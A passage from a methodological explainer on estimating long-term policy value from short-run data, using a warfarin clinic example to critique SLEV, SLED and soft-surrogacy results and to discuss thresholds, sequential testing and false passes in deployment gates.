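Suppose the clinic uses patients' first ten weeks to sort them into two groups: settled patients, whose INR has come into range and stayed there, and unsettled patients, who are all the others. Of the 5,000 past patients, 3,000 were settled, and 95% of them went two years without a stroke or major bleed. Of the 2,000 unsettled patients, 87.5% did, so the overall rate under the existing policy was 92%. Under the new policy, 400 of the 500 patients are settled after ten weeks, so the estimated policy value is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 87.5%, or 93.5%.

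In this example, the density ratio is 80% / 60%, or 1.33, for settled patients and 20% / 40%, or 0.5, for unsettled ones. With only two groups, the weights make no difference because f can equal each group's average. They matter when f is too simple to fit the records everywhere. For example, low and high INRs are both dangerous, so a straight line fits the risk badly. If most patients on the new policy have an INR between 2 and 3, the weights make the line fit well in that range, though it may fit badly elsewhere.

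An analyst can estimate the ratio by mixing the old and new records and training a classifier, a program that estimates how likely each record is to come from the new policy. Among the settled patients, 400 records come from the new policy and 3,000 from the old one. The analyst divides 400 by 3,000, multiplies by 10 because there are ten times as many old records overall, and again gets 1.33.

These weights are easier to obtain than importance sampling weights, which are products of action probabilities over the whole record. The density ratio compares early courses directly, so the analyst doesn't need to know how often doctors would have chosen each dose, or even which doses they chose.

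SLEV still requires coverage, but of early courses instead of actions. If the new policy pushes some patients' INR above 5 within weeks and no past patient had such a start, the ratio is infinite and f has to extrapolate. Nam, Chandak and Brunskill prove a bound on how much worse the predictions can be for new patients than for old ones. Its main terms are proportional to the largest density ratio and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of old records, and a further term covers errors in estimating the ratio. If an early course is 50 times as common under the new policy as in the records, the main terms are therefore 50 times as large, and the clinic would need 2,500 times as many records to make up for it.

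The proof also requires that the outcome depend on the early course in the same way under the old and new policies, an assumption stated only in a footnote. For a policy that keeps making decisions after the short run ends, the proof relies mainly on this assumption.

### Soft surrogacy

This is the soft surrogacy on which the clinic's check relies. In their follow-up, Nam, Nie and colleagues state it as an equation:

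E[later reward | x, new policy] = E[later reward | x, existing policy]

The economists' surrogate index relies on the usual form of surrogacy, which requires the later outcome to be independent of the policy given the early measurements, for every possible policy. That would be hard to defend for the clinic, because a policy could treat patients sensibly for ten weeks and then stop their warfarin. Soft surrogacy concerns only the two policies the clinic is comparing.

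A precursor from economics, *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (Battocchi, Dillon and colleagues, 2021), combined a long-term dataset of older treatments with a short-term dataset of new ones. According to Nam, Nie and colleagues, that work estimates the effect of a single new action with no further interventions, whereas they want to estimate the value of a policy that keeps using the new action until the end.

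They illustrate their assumption with maths software for schoolchildren. Some pupils log in regularly and do well in the end-of-year exam, while others gradually stop using it. A new policy adds human tutors, who spend the first week making sure that everyone logs in and then see each pupil twice a week. All pupils now start the year like the successful pupils of earlier years, and with the tutors' continued support they may well finish like them. If a school hired the tutors for the first week only, the early data would look the same, but the pupils who used to stop logging in might do so again in the second month. Soft surrogacy is plausible for the policy with continued tutoring and doubtful for the one-week policy, and a school can only tell them apart by considering what the policy will do after the first week.

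The clinic can do the same. Its written rule leaves the dose unchanged when the INR is in range. If the learned rule mostly does so too, settled patients will get nearly the same treatment under both rules from then on, so there is little reason for their later outcomes to differ. Unsettled patients will keep getting larger dose changes under the learned rule, so the assumption is much less likely to hold for them. The clinic can check how often the two rules would disagree in later weeks by applying both to the later visits in its old records.

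### When the assumption fails

Without soft surrogacy, the calculation still estimates something. The function f comes from patients who spent the later weeks on the existing policy, so its average over the new patients estimates

V(new, then existing) = E_new[early reward + E_existing[later reward | x]]

Nam, Nie and colleagues state in their appendix that this is the value of following the new policy for ten weeks and then returning to the existing one.

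Suppose the learned rule settles patients quickly but keeps making large dose changes, and these cause bleeding in the second year. Settled patients then stay well 90% of the time and unsettled patients 82.5% of the time, both five points lower than for past patients who began the same way. The policy's true value is 88.5%, below the clinic's minimum of 90%, but the estimate after ten weeks is 93.5%, so the policy passes. The estimate might still be accurate for a clinic that intended to use the new rule only for the first ten weeks.

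The error is the average difference between later outcomes under the two policies, given the same early course. Enrolling more patients narrows the margin around 93.5% but does not move the estimate closer to 88.5%. Nam, Nie and colleagues call their assumption "still quite strong" but argue that the value of this mixture can still show whether the new policy is an improvement. That is reasonable when most of a policy's benefit comes early. It is less reassuring for a safety check, because a calculation that returns patients to the old policy omits any harm from staying on the new one.

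### Protecting the estimate against a bad model

SLEV's estimate also depends on f being right, and Nam, Nie and colleagues reduce this dependence with a doubly robust estimator:

V̂ = (1/m) Σ_new f(xⱼ) + (1/N) Σ_old w(xᵢ)(Gᵢ − f(xᵢ))

The first part is the plain estimate. The second part uses the N old records to measure how far f misses the real outcomes, giving the most weight to early courses that are common under the new policy. If the clinic's model wrongly predicted 97% for settled patients, the plain estimate would be 95.1%. In the old records, settled patients did two points worse than predicted. They make up 80% of patients on the new policy, so the correction subtracts 1.6 points and restores the estimate to 93.5%. To avoid testing the model on the same data used to fit it, the analyst splits the data, fits f and w on one part, computes the estimate on the other, and then swaps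 the parts.

The remaining bias is the error in f times the relative error in w, averaged over patients on the new policy. If f is two points too high for everyone and every density ratio is 10% too low, the bias is only 0.2 points.

They tested this on an invented process in which soft surrogacy holds by construction, with 5,000 old records and 100 short runs. When they forced f to be linear although the true relation was curved, the error of the plain estimate rose from 0.002 to 0.914, while that of the doubly robust estimate stayed at 0.008. When they corrupted the density ratios instead, the error of a weighted regression rose from 0.079 to 0.388, while that of the doubly robust estimate barely changed, at 0.006. When everything was specified correctly, the plain estimate was the most accurate, with the doubly robust estimate slightly worse.

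Double robustness does not help if soft surrogacy fails. Both parts of the formula use outcomes from patients who stayed on the existing policy, so the doubly robust estimate would also be 93.5% in the late-bleeding example.

Saito and colleagues propose a partial remedy in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2024). Their estimator, LOPE, predicts the outcome from the next action as well as the early measurements, so it can account for some of what a policy does later. In tests on synthetic data with very noisy long-term outcomes, its mean squared error was 45% lower than that of a doubly robust method that ignored the early rewards. Its bias grew when surrogacy was severely violated. LOPE was designed for single decisions and accounts for only one action after the short run. It must also learn that action's effect from old records, which contain no data on a new drug.

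### Simulating the remaining weeks

Nam, Chandak and Brunskill also propose a method that keeps patients on the new policy throughout. SLED, for short-long estimation of dynamics, begins with a general model of how patients move from one state to the next. The analyst fits it to the old records, without using the actions, by choosing the parameters θ that minimise

Σ_old (f(sₜ; θ) − sₜ₊₁)²

where sₜ is the state at step t. The short run of the new policy is too small to fit such a model from scratch. The analyst therefore keeps θ fixed and fits only a few extra parameters, λ, which adapt the model to the new policy:

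Σ_new (f(sₜ; θ, λ) − sₜ₊₁)²

The adapted model starts from each patient's last observed state and predicts the following states one at a time until the end of the full horizon. The estimated value is the reward observed so far plus the rewards of the predicted states. The method draws on LoRA, which adapts a large language model to a new task by training a small number of additional parameters.

At the clinic, the general model might be that a patient's distance from an INR of 2.5, the middle of the range, shrinks to 0.8 times its size by the next visit. The analyst re-estimates this one number from the new patients and gets 0.6. A patient with an INR of 1.5 should then reach 1.9, 2.14 and 2.28 at the next three visits, compared with 1.7, 1.86 and 1.99 under the existing policy.

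SLED replaces soft surrogacy with other assumptions. The next state must depend only on the present one, and the new policy must change the old pattern in a way that a few numbers can describe. The pattern of the first ten weeks must also hold for two years. SLED also requires a known formula for the reward in each state. The clinic would need to know the risk of a stroke or bleed at every INR, which is itself a research question.

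A model fitted in this way can also hide safety problems, because it predicts the average next state. If a rule overcorrects so that a patient's INR is equally likely to be 1.5 or 3.5 at the next visit, the model predicts 2.5, which is perfect control. Nam, Chandak and Brunskill consider only models that predict a single next state and suggest that others could extend the idea.

### Simulated patients with HIV or on dialysis

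All the clinical results for SLEV, soft surrogacy and the doubly robust estimator come from simulators (sets of equations that imitate how patients respond to treatment) rather than real patients. The simulated patients on the old and new policies also start from the same range of conditions, so the two groups are comparable. But the clinic's 500 new patients might be younger than its past patients, or more willing to try something new, in ways its records don't show.

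Nam, Chandak and Brunskill tested SLEV on the HIV simulator that they also used to flag unsafe policies. The simulator describes a patient with six numbers, and at each of 200 five-day steps a policy decides whether to give each of two types of drug. The historical data came from 70 policies that always gave at least one drug. The 40 new policies could also give neither, which the historical policies never did. The researchers removed the original simulator's penalty for drug use because SLEV needs a reward that depends only on the state. A check built this way would miss a drug's side effects unless they showed up in the recorded state.

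In the dialysis simulator, a policy sets the monthly dose of darbepoetin alfa, a drug that raises haemoglobin, for 30 months. The 200 past policies chose from a fixed list of doses between 0 and 1 on the simulator's scale. The 40 new policies raised or lowered the dose by 25% at a time and could go above 1, higher than any dose in the records.

The researchers observed between 2.5% and 25% of the full horizon. Ten percent was 100 days of HIV treatment or three months of dialysis. With short runs, SLEV predicted the policy values more accurately than any alternative in both simulators. Fitted Q-evaluation did poorly because it had no data on the new actions. Simple extrapolation was unreliable. Multiplying the latest reward by the length of the horizon worked very well for HIV after 50 steps, when most patients had stabilised, but badly for dialysis.

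One HIV policy had very low rewards at first but ended with a total of 313.7. SLEV predicted 295.9 using regression, while extrapolating from the average reward gave 5.9 and extrapolating from the latest reward gave 40.6. In the dialysis simulator, a policy with a value of 7.9 earned more in the first two months than one with a value of 8.39, but SLEV still ranked them correctly, predicting 7.86 and 8.41. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how well SLEV typically performs.

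The results are less informative about the clinic for two reasons. Nam, Chandak and Brunskill set every density ratio to 1 in both simulators, so they did not test the reweighting step there. They also had records from 70 or 200 different policies, each followed to the end. With that many policies, a regression can learn which kind of policy usually produces a given kind of beginning, and how such policies turn out. The clinic's records come from one old policy and show only how that policy continues.

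### How large the HIV errors are

Nam, Nie and colleagues studied this harder case with a single existing policy. In their version of the HIV simulator, the existing policy gives each type of drug in a small or a large dose, and the new policy replaces every small dose with none. They had 2,500 full-length records and 500 short runs. The existing policy has a true value of 337.01 and the new one 404.87, a difference of 67.86. Some of that difference may not come from the doses, because the simulated doctors departed from the existing policy at random 5% of the time but always followed the new one.

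The reported error of the plain estimate after 10 steps is 68.15, labeled as a mean squared error. If the label is correct, the typical error is the square root, about 8.3 points, or 2% of the true value. That would be an excellent result after only 5% of the horizon, and the estimate would capture most of the improvement. If 68.15 is an ordinary difference, the error is as large as the improvement, and the estimate is roughly the value of the old policy.

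The appendix gives the errors for eight new policies after 20 steps, which makes it possible to check.

| True value of new policy | Difference from existing policy | Error of LOPE | Error of plain estimate | Error of weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 342.49 | 5.48 | 5.38 | 6.41 | 8.68 |
| 350.55 | 13.54 | 13.43 | 12.83 | 0.61 |
| 401.89 | 64.88 | 64.78 | 64.70 | 51.60 |
| 404.87 | 67.86 | 67.75 | 67.15 | 53.21 |
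| 407.44 | 70.43 | 70.33 | 69.73 | 56.07 |
| 411.18 | 74.17 | 74.06 | 73.84 | 62.16 |
| 417.37 | 80.36 | 80.26 | 79.66 | 66.78 |
| 419.94 | 82.93 | 82.83 | 82.22 | 68.57 |

The errors are almost certainly not squared. In every row, LOPE's error is 0.10 or 0.11 below the difference between the policies. Ordinary errors would follow that difference this closely if LOPE had returned about 337.1 every time, but squared errors would be unlikely to. The error listed for extrapolation from the average reward also suggests ordinary errors. For the main policy it is 403.83, almost the policy's entire value, which would make sense if the early rewards are tiny and the extrapolation comes out near zero.

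On that reading, the plain estimate after 20 steps was close to 337.7 for nearly every policy. The weighted estimate was better, but its errors imply that it put all eight policies between about 349 and 352, although their true values run from 342 to 420. An analyst could not have told a modest improvement from a large one with either estimate. For the main policy, the researchers' best estimator after 20 steps was a doubly robust one with a weighted regression. Its error was 50.61, so it recovered about a quarter of the improvement. After 10 steps, both weighted versions had errors above 70, which is larger than the error from assuming that the new policy was as good as the old one.

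An estimator that returns roughly the old policy's value whatever the new policy does is a bigger problem for safety than for finding improvements. It would probably do the same for a harmful policy, and the clinic would read that as a pass. The test included no harmful policy, since all eight were better than the existing one.

At least two explanations are possible. The patients' starting conditions varied by only 5%, so the old records may have contained too little variety for a regression to learn from. Or the estimates may have been accurate for the wrong quantity, because 20 steps of the new policy followed by 180 steps of the old one might be worth only slightly more than 337. Nam, Nie and colleagues accept that soft surrogacy probably does not hold in their simulators. The published errors don't show which is right.

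A longer run did not reliably help either. The same doubly robust estimator had an error of 57.80 after 5 steps, 70.90 after 10, 50.61 after 20 and 55.26 after 50. A longer run contains more information about the new policy, but it also gives the regression more inputs and lets the new patients drift further from the old ones. After 50 steps, multiplying the latest reward by 200 gave an error of 31.79, lower than that of every regression. The researchers leave open how to choose the short horizon.

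### The sepsis simulator

The results are more encouraging for the sepsis simulation, in which a new policy adds vasopressors to antibiotics and ventilation. A patient earns 1 point for discharge and −1 for death, and the simulation lasts at most 20 steps. The existing policy has a value of −0.178 and the new one −0.006, a difference of 0.172. After two steps, the errors of the four soft-surrogate estimators were 0.03 or 0.04. After four steps, they were 0.01 or 0.02, about the same as the error of 0.02 from following 500 patients to the end.

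These figures are also labelled "mean squared error", and again the label seems wrong. A patient's total lies between −1 and 1, so the average of 500 patients has a standard error of at most 0.045, or 0.002 when squared. The listed error for following 500 patients to the end is ten times that squared value. The errors after two steps are about a fifth of the gap between the policies if the figures are ordinary differences, but typically 0.17 to 0.20, as large as the gap, if the figures are squares. Under either reading, the estimates did well in one simulator and badly in the other.

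Even in sepsis, the estimates became less accurate as the new policy moved further from the old one. For the best of eight new policies, whose value was 0.119, the errors after two steps were between 0.13 and 0.15. Assuming that every patient still in hospital would end with zero points would have given an error of only 0.002. For the main policy, the same assumption gave an error of 0.07, about twice that of the soft-surrogate estimates. Some patients had also died or gone home within the two steps, so part of the outcome was already known. At the clinic, that would apply to only about four of the 500 patients.

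Nam, Nie and colleagues suggest that their methods could shorten a 20-week trial to two weeks. Their sepsis results give some support for this, but their HIV results do not if the errors are ordinary differences.

### A test on real batteries

The only real-world data in either study come from lithium-ion batteries. Nam, Chandak and Brunskill used other researchers' measurements of 41 batteries for training and 83 for testing. They tried to predict from the first five charging cycles whether each test battery would last more than 550 cycles. For SLEV they used an existing classifier based on how the discharge curve changed between the fourth and fifth cycles. For SLED they fitted one general curve of battery capacity loss, then estimated mainly where on that curve each new battery's life would end.

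With all 41 training batteries, SLEV classified 86.7% of the test batteries correctly and SLED 74.6%. The researchers then removed every training battery that had lasted 700 cycles or more, which left 24. SLEV's accuracy fell to 26.5%, while SLED's stayed at 74.6%. The researchers conclude that SLED works better when the old records differ sharply from the new cases.

SLED's advantage is smaller than it looks. Giving every test battery the most common label from training also scored 26.5%. Since there are only two labels, giving every battery the other label would have scored 73.5%, or 61 of 83, and SLED got 62 right. Its accuracy was stable, but this test provides little evidence that it could tell long-lived batteries from short-lived ones.

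SLEV's failure is the more useful result. The researchers had removed batteries based on how long they lasted, so among batteries with the same first five cycles, only the shorter-lived ones remained. This changed the relationship SLEV has to learn between early course and outcome. Density ratios can't correct for this change because they adjust only for how common each early course is.

The clinic could make the same mistake without noticing. If it trains its model only on patients with a complete two-year record of INR readings, it leaves out those who died of a stroke or stopped warfarin after a bleed. The patients who remain did better than others with the same first ten weeks, so the model will predict that the new patients will do better too.

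## Turning an early estimate into a decision to continue or stop

To decide whether to continue or stop based on an estimate such as 93.5%, the clinic needs to set the lowest acceptable result, how much uncertainty it will tolerate and how often it will check the data.

### Where to put the threshold

In their HIV flagging test, Nam, Chandak and Brunskill used the returns of many past policies to set their threshold of 100. The clinic has records of only one earlier policy, so it set an absolute minimum of 90%, two percentage points below that policy's value.

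Setting the minimum slightly below the existing policy's value can let small losses add up over repeated replacements. If the clinic replaces its rule five times, each time accepting a policy up to two percentage points worse than the last, the policy's value could fall from 92% to 82% without failing a check. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) addresses this problem for programs that rewrite their own instructions and tools. Lonkar compares each new version with a fixed reference version on the abilities that must not get worse, and requires a separate test before anyone changes the reference. For the clinic, this would mean keeping the 90% minimum for every later policy.

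Lonkar also requires a new version to improve at least one main objective by a meaningful amount, stay within a set margin on every protected ability, and pass every mandatory check, whatever its other scores. The clinic could similarly set a separate minimum for patients with kidney disease, because an overall figure of 93% might hide bleeding in that group. Each added condition makes a sound policy more likely to fail by chance, so the list should be short. Lonkar supports the design with proofs and a stylised simulation but does not test it on a real system.

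### Counting false passes and false stops

If 5 of 50 policies in the HIV test were unsafe, passing every policy would have been 90% accurate. But the description of the simulator lists only 40 new policies, and with 5 unsafe ones among 40, the accuracy would be 87.5%. Nam, Chandak and Brunskill excluded a method that predicts the average past return for every new policy from the comparison, because it can't tell good policies from bad. That method would almost certainly have passed every policy, giving it the same accuracy.

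The test was probably also easier than the clinic's task. The researchers varied how long they trained each policy, and the briefly trained ones were generally poor. A policy with a return below 100, when good ones exceed 300, is a gross failure, whereas the clinic is worried about a policy that is a few percentage points worse.

Counting missed unsafe policies and wrongly flagged sound ones separately is more informative. Suppose an organisation checks 100 new policies, 10 of which are unsafe, and the check catches 80% of the unsafe policies and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. The check would miss 2 unsafe policies and wrongly flag 9 sound ones.

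| | Stopped | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe policies | 8 | 2 (false passes) | 10 |
| Sound policies | 9 (false stops) | 81 | 90 |

The check classifies 89 of the 100 policies correctly, one fewer than if it had passed them all, but it stops eight of the ten unsafe ones. Of the 17 policies it stops, 47% are unsafe, compared with 2.4% of the 83 it passes.

These percentages depend on how common unsafe policies are. If 30 of the 100 policies were unsafe, the same check would pass 6 unsafe policies and 63 sound ones, so 8.7% of passing policies would be unsafe. An organisation that tries out careless designs should therefore trust a pass less than one that tries out careful designs, even if both use the same check.

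### How likely harm must be before stopping

Let p be the probability that a policy is harmful, given everything the organisation knows. If it continues, the expected cost is p times the cost of a false pass. If it stops, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a false stop. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

p × C_pass > (1 − p) × C_stop

where C_pass and C_stop are the costs of a false pass and a false stop. Rearranged, this becomes

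p > C_stop / (C_pass + C_stop)

If a false pass is 20 times worse than a false stop, the organisation should stop a policy when the probability that it is unsound exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. It should therefore stop even a policy that is 94% likely to be sound. If the two errors are equally bad, the cutoff is 50%.

If 10 of the 100 policies are unsafe, each has a 10% chance of being unsafe. That is above the 5% cutoff, so without a check the organisation would have to stop them all. Policies that pass the check have a 2.4% chance of being unsafe, so they can continue. If a false stop counts as one unit and passing an unsafe policy counts as 20, the errors add up to 2 × 20 + 9 = 49 units with the check, 90 if the organisation stops everything and 200 if it passes everything. If 30 of the 100 policies are unsafe, even a policy that passes has an 8.7% chance of being unsafe, which is above the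 cutoff, so the check is too weak to justify continuing with any policy.

The clinic can compare the harm from the two possible errors by counting strokes and bleeds. Passing a policy that raises events by half would cause about 18 extra events among the 500 patients over the remaining 94 weeks. Stopping a policy that would have cut events by a tenth would lead to about 3.6 extra events over the same period. The ratio is 5 to 1, which puts the cutoff at about 17%. But the clinic can revise a stopped policy and try again. If that takes six months, stopping by mistake leads to only about one extra event, so the ratio becomes 18 to 1 and the cutoff falls to about 5%.

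The other input is p, the probability that the true value is below 90%. If the estimate is 91% and the 95% interval runs from 86% to 96%, p is about 35%, assuming a normal distribution. That figure is only as reliable as the interval, which may leave out the largest source of error.

### What a tiny p-value leaves out

Nam, Nie and colleagues suggest using a t-test to tell quickly whether a new policy differs from the old one. The test compares the predicted outcomes of patients on the new policy with the recorded outcomes of patients on the old one. Its p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the true averages were equal.

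In the sepsis simulation, LOPE and the soft-surrogate methods all had p-values of at most one in a million after two steps. But LOPE's listed error of 0.14 was about four times theirs and nearly as large as the true difference between the policies, so a low p-value did not show that a method was accurate.

The HIV results are more worrying. If the published errors are ordinary differences and the estimates were too low, each estimate equals the new policy's true value of 404.87 minus its error. Each estimate can then be compared with the existing policy's value of 337.01.

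| Method | Steps observed | Error | Implied estimate | Implied difference from existing policy | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 68.15 | 336.72 | −0.29 | at least 0.5 |
| Plain | 20 | 67.15 | 337.72 | +0.71 | at least 0.05 |
| LOPE | 10 | 69.95 | 334.92 | −2.09 | at most 0.00001 |
| Doubly robust, weighted | 10 | 70.90 | 333.97 | −3.04 | at most 0.000001 |
| Weighted | 10 | 71.51 | 333.36 | −3.65 | at most 0.000001 |
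| Weighted | 20 | 53.21 | 351.66 | +14.65 | at most 0.000001 |

The p-values fit this reading, since they are large where the implied estimate is almost exactly 337 and tiny where it is a few points away. After ten steps, both weighted methods seem to have produced overwhelming evidence that the new policy was worse than the old one, when it was 68 points better. The researchers count these results as successes because the test checks only whether the policies differ. Their main text also reports p-values below one in a million for the plain method after 10 and 20 steps, which contradicts the figures in their appendix.

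The test compares the difference only with sampling noise, the chance variation from one patient to the next. That noise was small because the simulated patients all started in nearly the same condition and the test paired results from the same starting condition, so a gap of three points could produce a p-value this small. A flaw in the prediction model can shift all 500 predictions in the same direction. The test can't detect such a shift because it moves the average without adding noise, and more patients would only make the p-value smaller.

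The clinic would have the same problem. It has 500 predictions averaging 93.5% and 5,000 past outcomes averaging 92%. Each prediction is either 95% or 87.5%, so the predictions vary far less than real outcomes, which are each 0% or 100%. The t-test gives a p-value of about 0.0002. The p-value is the same in the late-bleeding example, where the true value is 88.5%, because the ten-week data are the same.

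Suppose instead that the clinic waited two years and found that 93.5% of the 500 patients had stayed well. The p-value would be about 0.2, so the prediction would look more convincing than the result it predicts. The prediction's extra precision comes from the outcomes of 5,000 past patients, and it is justified if soft surrogacy holds but not otherwise.

Testing for any difference is also wrong for a gate, because a harmful policy with noisy data may show no significant difference from the old one, and a careless reader would take that as a pass. The clinic should instead require evidence that the policy value is above 90% and work out how large a hidden error would overturn the decision. The estimate of 93.5% has a standard error of about 0.4 points from sampling noise. To keep the probability of a value below 90% under 5%, the clinic has to subtract about 0.6 points, which leaves 92.9%.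 The policy therefore passes unless the later weeks bring at least 2.9 points of harm that the early data didn't predict. Doctors can judge whether that much late harm is plausible. In the late-bleeding example, the late harm is five points.

Measuring the hidden error would be better. For each new version, Lonkar scores a fresh sample twice, once with the everyday evaluator and once with a more trusted procedure, and corrects for the difference. The clinic cannot do this at ten weeks because it has no trusted procedure for two-year outcomes.

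Watching the early data more closely may not help either. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) simulated delays of 30 to 180 days in learning which of about 590,000 transactions were fraudulent. Monitoring without the outcomes caught every simulated change in the mix of transactions, but missed changes that affected only which transactions were fraudulent.

### Looking more than once

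If the clinic repeats the check at every visit, a false alarm becomes more likely, because each look could produce a striking result by chance. Suppose two policies are equally good and an analyst runs an ordinary 5% test at regular intervals as the data accumulate. The probability of at least one false alarm is about 8% with two looks, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty. This probability grows more slowly than it would across separate experiments because each look reuses the earlier data.

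Extra looks can cause false stops or false passes, depending on the gate. If the clinic stops as soon as the new policy looks significantly worse, they cause more false stops. If it holds until the estimate is convincingly above 90% and then continues, they cause more false passes, because a slightly substandard policy has to clear the threshold by chance only once. Without a correction, each repeat check gives the policy another chance to pass, even though holding and checking again may feel careful.

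Clinical trials that test their data repeatedly as it accumulates use group-sequential designs, which make each test stricter so that the total false-positive rate stays at 5%. With five equally spaced analyses, a Pocock boundary requires a p-value below about 0.016 every time. An O'Brien–Fleming boundary requires about 0.000005 at the first analysis, then 0.0013, 0.008, 0.023 and finally 0.041. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary makes the last test almost as easy to pass as a single test, but the trial will hardly ever stop at the first analysis.

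A strict early boundary suits a claim of benefit better than a search for harm, so the clinic might use one for declaring the new policy better and a looser one for stopping it. If the clinic can't fix the dates of its checks in advance, it can use alpha spending, which sets how much of the 5% chance of a false positive it may have used by the time it has a given share of the data.

Confidence sequences allow any number of looks. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one planned moment. A 95% confidence sequence has a 95% chance of containing it at every moment, so the analyst can look after each patient and stop for any reason, as Solozobov notes. For outcomes scored 0 or 1, one version puts the interval after n patients at the average so far, plus or minus

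½ × √((n + ρ) × ln((n + ρ) / (0.0025ρ))) / n

where ρ is a number that the analyst fixes beforehand to make the interval narrowest around a chosen sample size, and 0.0025 is the square of the 5% error rate. With ρ at 100 and 500 patients, the margin is 6.8 points. A single-look interval based on the same cautious assumption about variation has a margin of 4.4 points. To get the same precision, the clinic would need about 2.4 times as many patients.

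All three methods assume that every look estimates the same quantity. The clinic's estimates don't quite meet this assumption because, without soft surrogacy, each one describes a return to the old policy at the time of that look. If harm builds up gradually, the estimates will fall from one look to the next, and a stopping boundary can't correct for the harm that the first look left out.

### Approve, reject or keep testing

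*Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) presents a three-way gate like the clinic's for programs that land a simulated aircraft. A landing counts as safe only if the aircraft's position, speed, angle and landing-leg contact are all within limits. The program must land safely at least 95% of the time.

The evaluators start by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then update their beliefs after each landing. After S safe landings and F unsafe ones, their beliefs follow a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + F, which gives the probability that the true success rate is at least 95%. They approve the program if this probability reaches 95%, reject it if it falls to 5%, and otherwise keep testing. They allow no decision before 30 landings and stop testing after 100.

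If every failure rate is considered equally likely at the start, then after n safe landings in a row, the probability that the true rate is below 5% is 1 − 0.95ⁿ⁺¹. This is only 43% after ten landings but more than 99.9% after 200. If a program needs a probability of at least 95% to continue, one with a perfect record passes after 58 landings.

Jiang and Yang tested 12 programs, most of them saved at different stages of training. The gate rejected nine within 32 landings and approved one, which landed safely 99% of the time. It had not reached a decision on the other two by the end. One had a success rate of 95.7%, so a simple 95% cutoff would have approved it, but the gate calculated only a 57% probability that it met the requirement.

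Jiang and Yang report that the successful program was approved at landing 74, which is inconsistent with the rule. Under the rule, the program should have passed at landing 58 if it had no unsafe landings, and could not have passed before landing 92 if it had one.

They also don't report how often the gate would approve an inadequate program, but this can be calculated from the rule. A program whose true success rate is just under 95% has a 5.1% chance of passing at landing 58 with no failures and a further 2.7% chance of passing at landing 92 with one. With two failures, it can't pass within 100 landings. Its total chance of passing is therefore 7.8%, compared with 3.7% if they had checked only once, after 100 landings. Repeated checks roughly double the rate of false passes here, even though the rule requires 95% confidence at each check.

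The gate also leaves many good programs without approval. A program with a true success rate of 97% would have only about a 28% chance of approval within 100 landings.

Simulated landings use few resources and show their results at once, so there is little to lose by continuing to test. At the clinic, holding keeps 500 patients on the new policy, which may be harming them. The estimate of 91% came with a 35% probability of harm. If a false stop again counts as one unit of loss and a false pass as 20, continuing has an expected loss of 0.35 × 20 = 7 units, and stopping has an expected loss of 0.65. Perfect information could therefore save at most 0.65 units. If the harm is spread evenly over the remaining 94 weeks, holding for four weeks adds an expected loss of 0.35 × 20 × 4/94, or about 0.3 units. The clinic should hold only if four more weeks of INR readings would remove nearly half of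 the expected loss from stopping. If that seems unlikely, it should return the patients to the written rule while it decides what to do next.

A three-way gate also needs a rule for cases that are still unresolved when testing ends. Two of the landing programs still had the verdict "continue" after all 100 of their landings. If a false pass is far worse than a false stop, the clinic should treat an unresolved case as a stop.

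### Harms too rare to appear

Suppose 300 patients have followed the new policy for ten weeks and none has had a fatal bleed. If the true risk is r, the chance of this is (1 − r)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when r is about 1%. The data are therefore compatible with a risk of nearly one in a hundred. In general, if none of n patients has an event, the upper 95% confidence limit on the risk is about 3/n. To rule out a risk of one in a thousand, the clinic would need about 3,000 patients without an event.

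The limit applies only to the ten weeks. If the risk stayed at 1% in every ten-week period, about 10% of patients would have a fatal bleed within two years. The data from 300 event-free patients can't rule this out, though nobody expects a dosing rule to be that dangerous.

Showing that a rare harm has become more common takes even more patients. If the old policy causes a certain complication in 0.5% of patients and the new one in 1%, the clinic needs about 4,700 patients on each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a single test at the 5% significance level. Predicting the outcome from INR readings helps only if the complication is related to INR and the old records contain enough cases to learn from.

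Some rare failures are visible in the recommendation itself, such as a dose ten times too high because the program misread a missing value. The clinic can look for these without putting patients at risk by running the program on the about 130,000 visits in its 5,000 two-year records. If no absurd dose appears and the visits are roughly independent, such errors probably occur in fewer than 1 in 40,000 similar visits. This check won't detect harms that depend on how patients react to the new doses.

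### Choosing the best of many candidates

If the clinic tries several policies and keeps the one with the highest estimate, that estimate will usually be too high. Suppose 20 policies all have a true value of 92%, and each estimate has a standard error of two points. By chance alone, the highest of the 20 estimates will be about 95.7% on average.

When the candidates actually differ, the winner is probably better than average, but by less than estimated. If true values vary around 92% with a standard deviation of one point, the clinic should expect only a fifth of an estimate's distance from 92% to be real. This fraction is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the estimation error, here 1 / (1 + 4). A policy estimated at 96% therefore has an expected value of about 92.8%.

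Selecting among several policies also increases false passes. If 20 policies are all just below the minimum and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64% when the tests are independent. The clinic can reduce that chance by dividing the 5% among the candidates and testing each at the 0.25% level. Each estimate must then exceed the minimum by 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.6.

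If the clinic doesn't know how many candidates there will be, it can give each one a smaller share than the last. One schedule gives candidate number j a share of 5% / (j(j + 1)), which is 2.5% for the first and 0.83% for the second. The shares never add up to more than 5%, however long the list becomes.

Lonkar combines this kind of division with a final test on fresh data. Developers can build candidates on one dataset and compare them on another, but they must stop changing the chosen candidate before anyone collects the final test data. If they change it in response to that test, they need new data for the next test. At the clinic, this would mean running the chosen policy on another group of patients and basing the decision only on that group's results.

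The final test can require a lot of data. Lonkar uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any bounded scores but doesn't give a smaller margin when the scores vary little. For paired scores between 0 and 1, the margin is √(2 ln(1/α) / n), where α is the allowed error rate and n is the number of pairs. A margin of two percentage points at α = 0.05 requires about 15,000 pairs, before any allowance for errors in the evaluator. Dividing α among 20 candidates raises this to about 30,000. A clinic with 500 patients would need a less conservative bound, or fewer candidates and a much larger effect.

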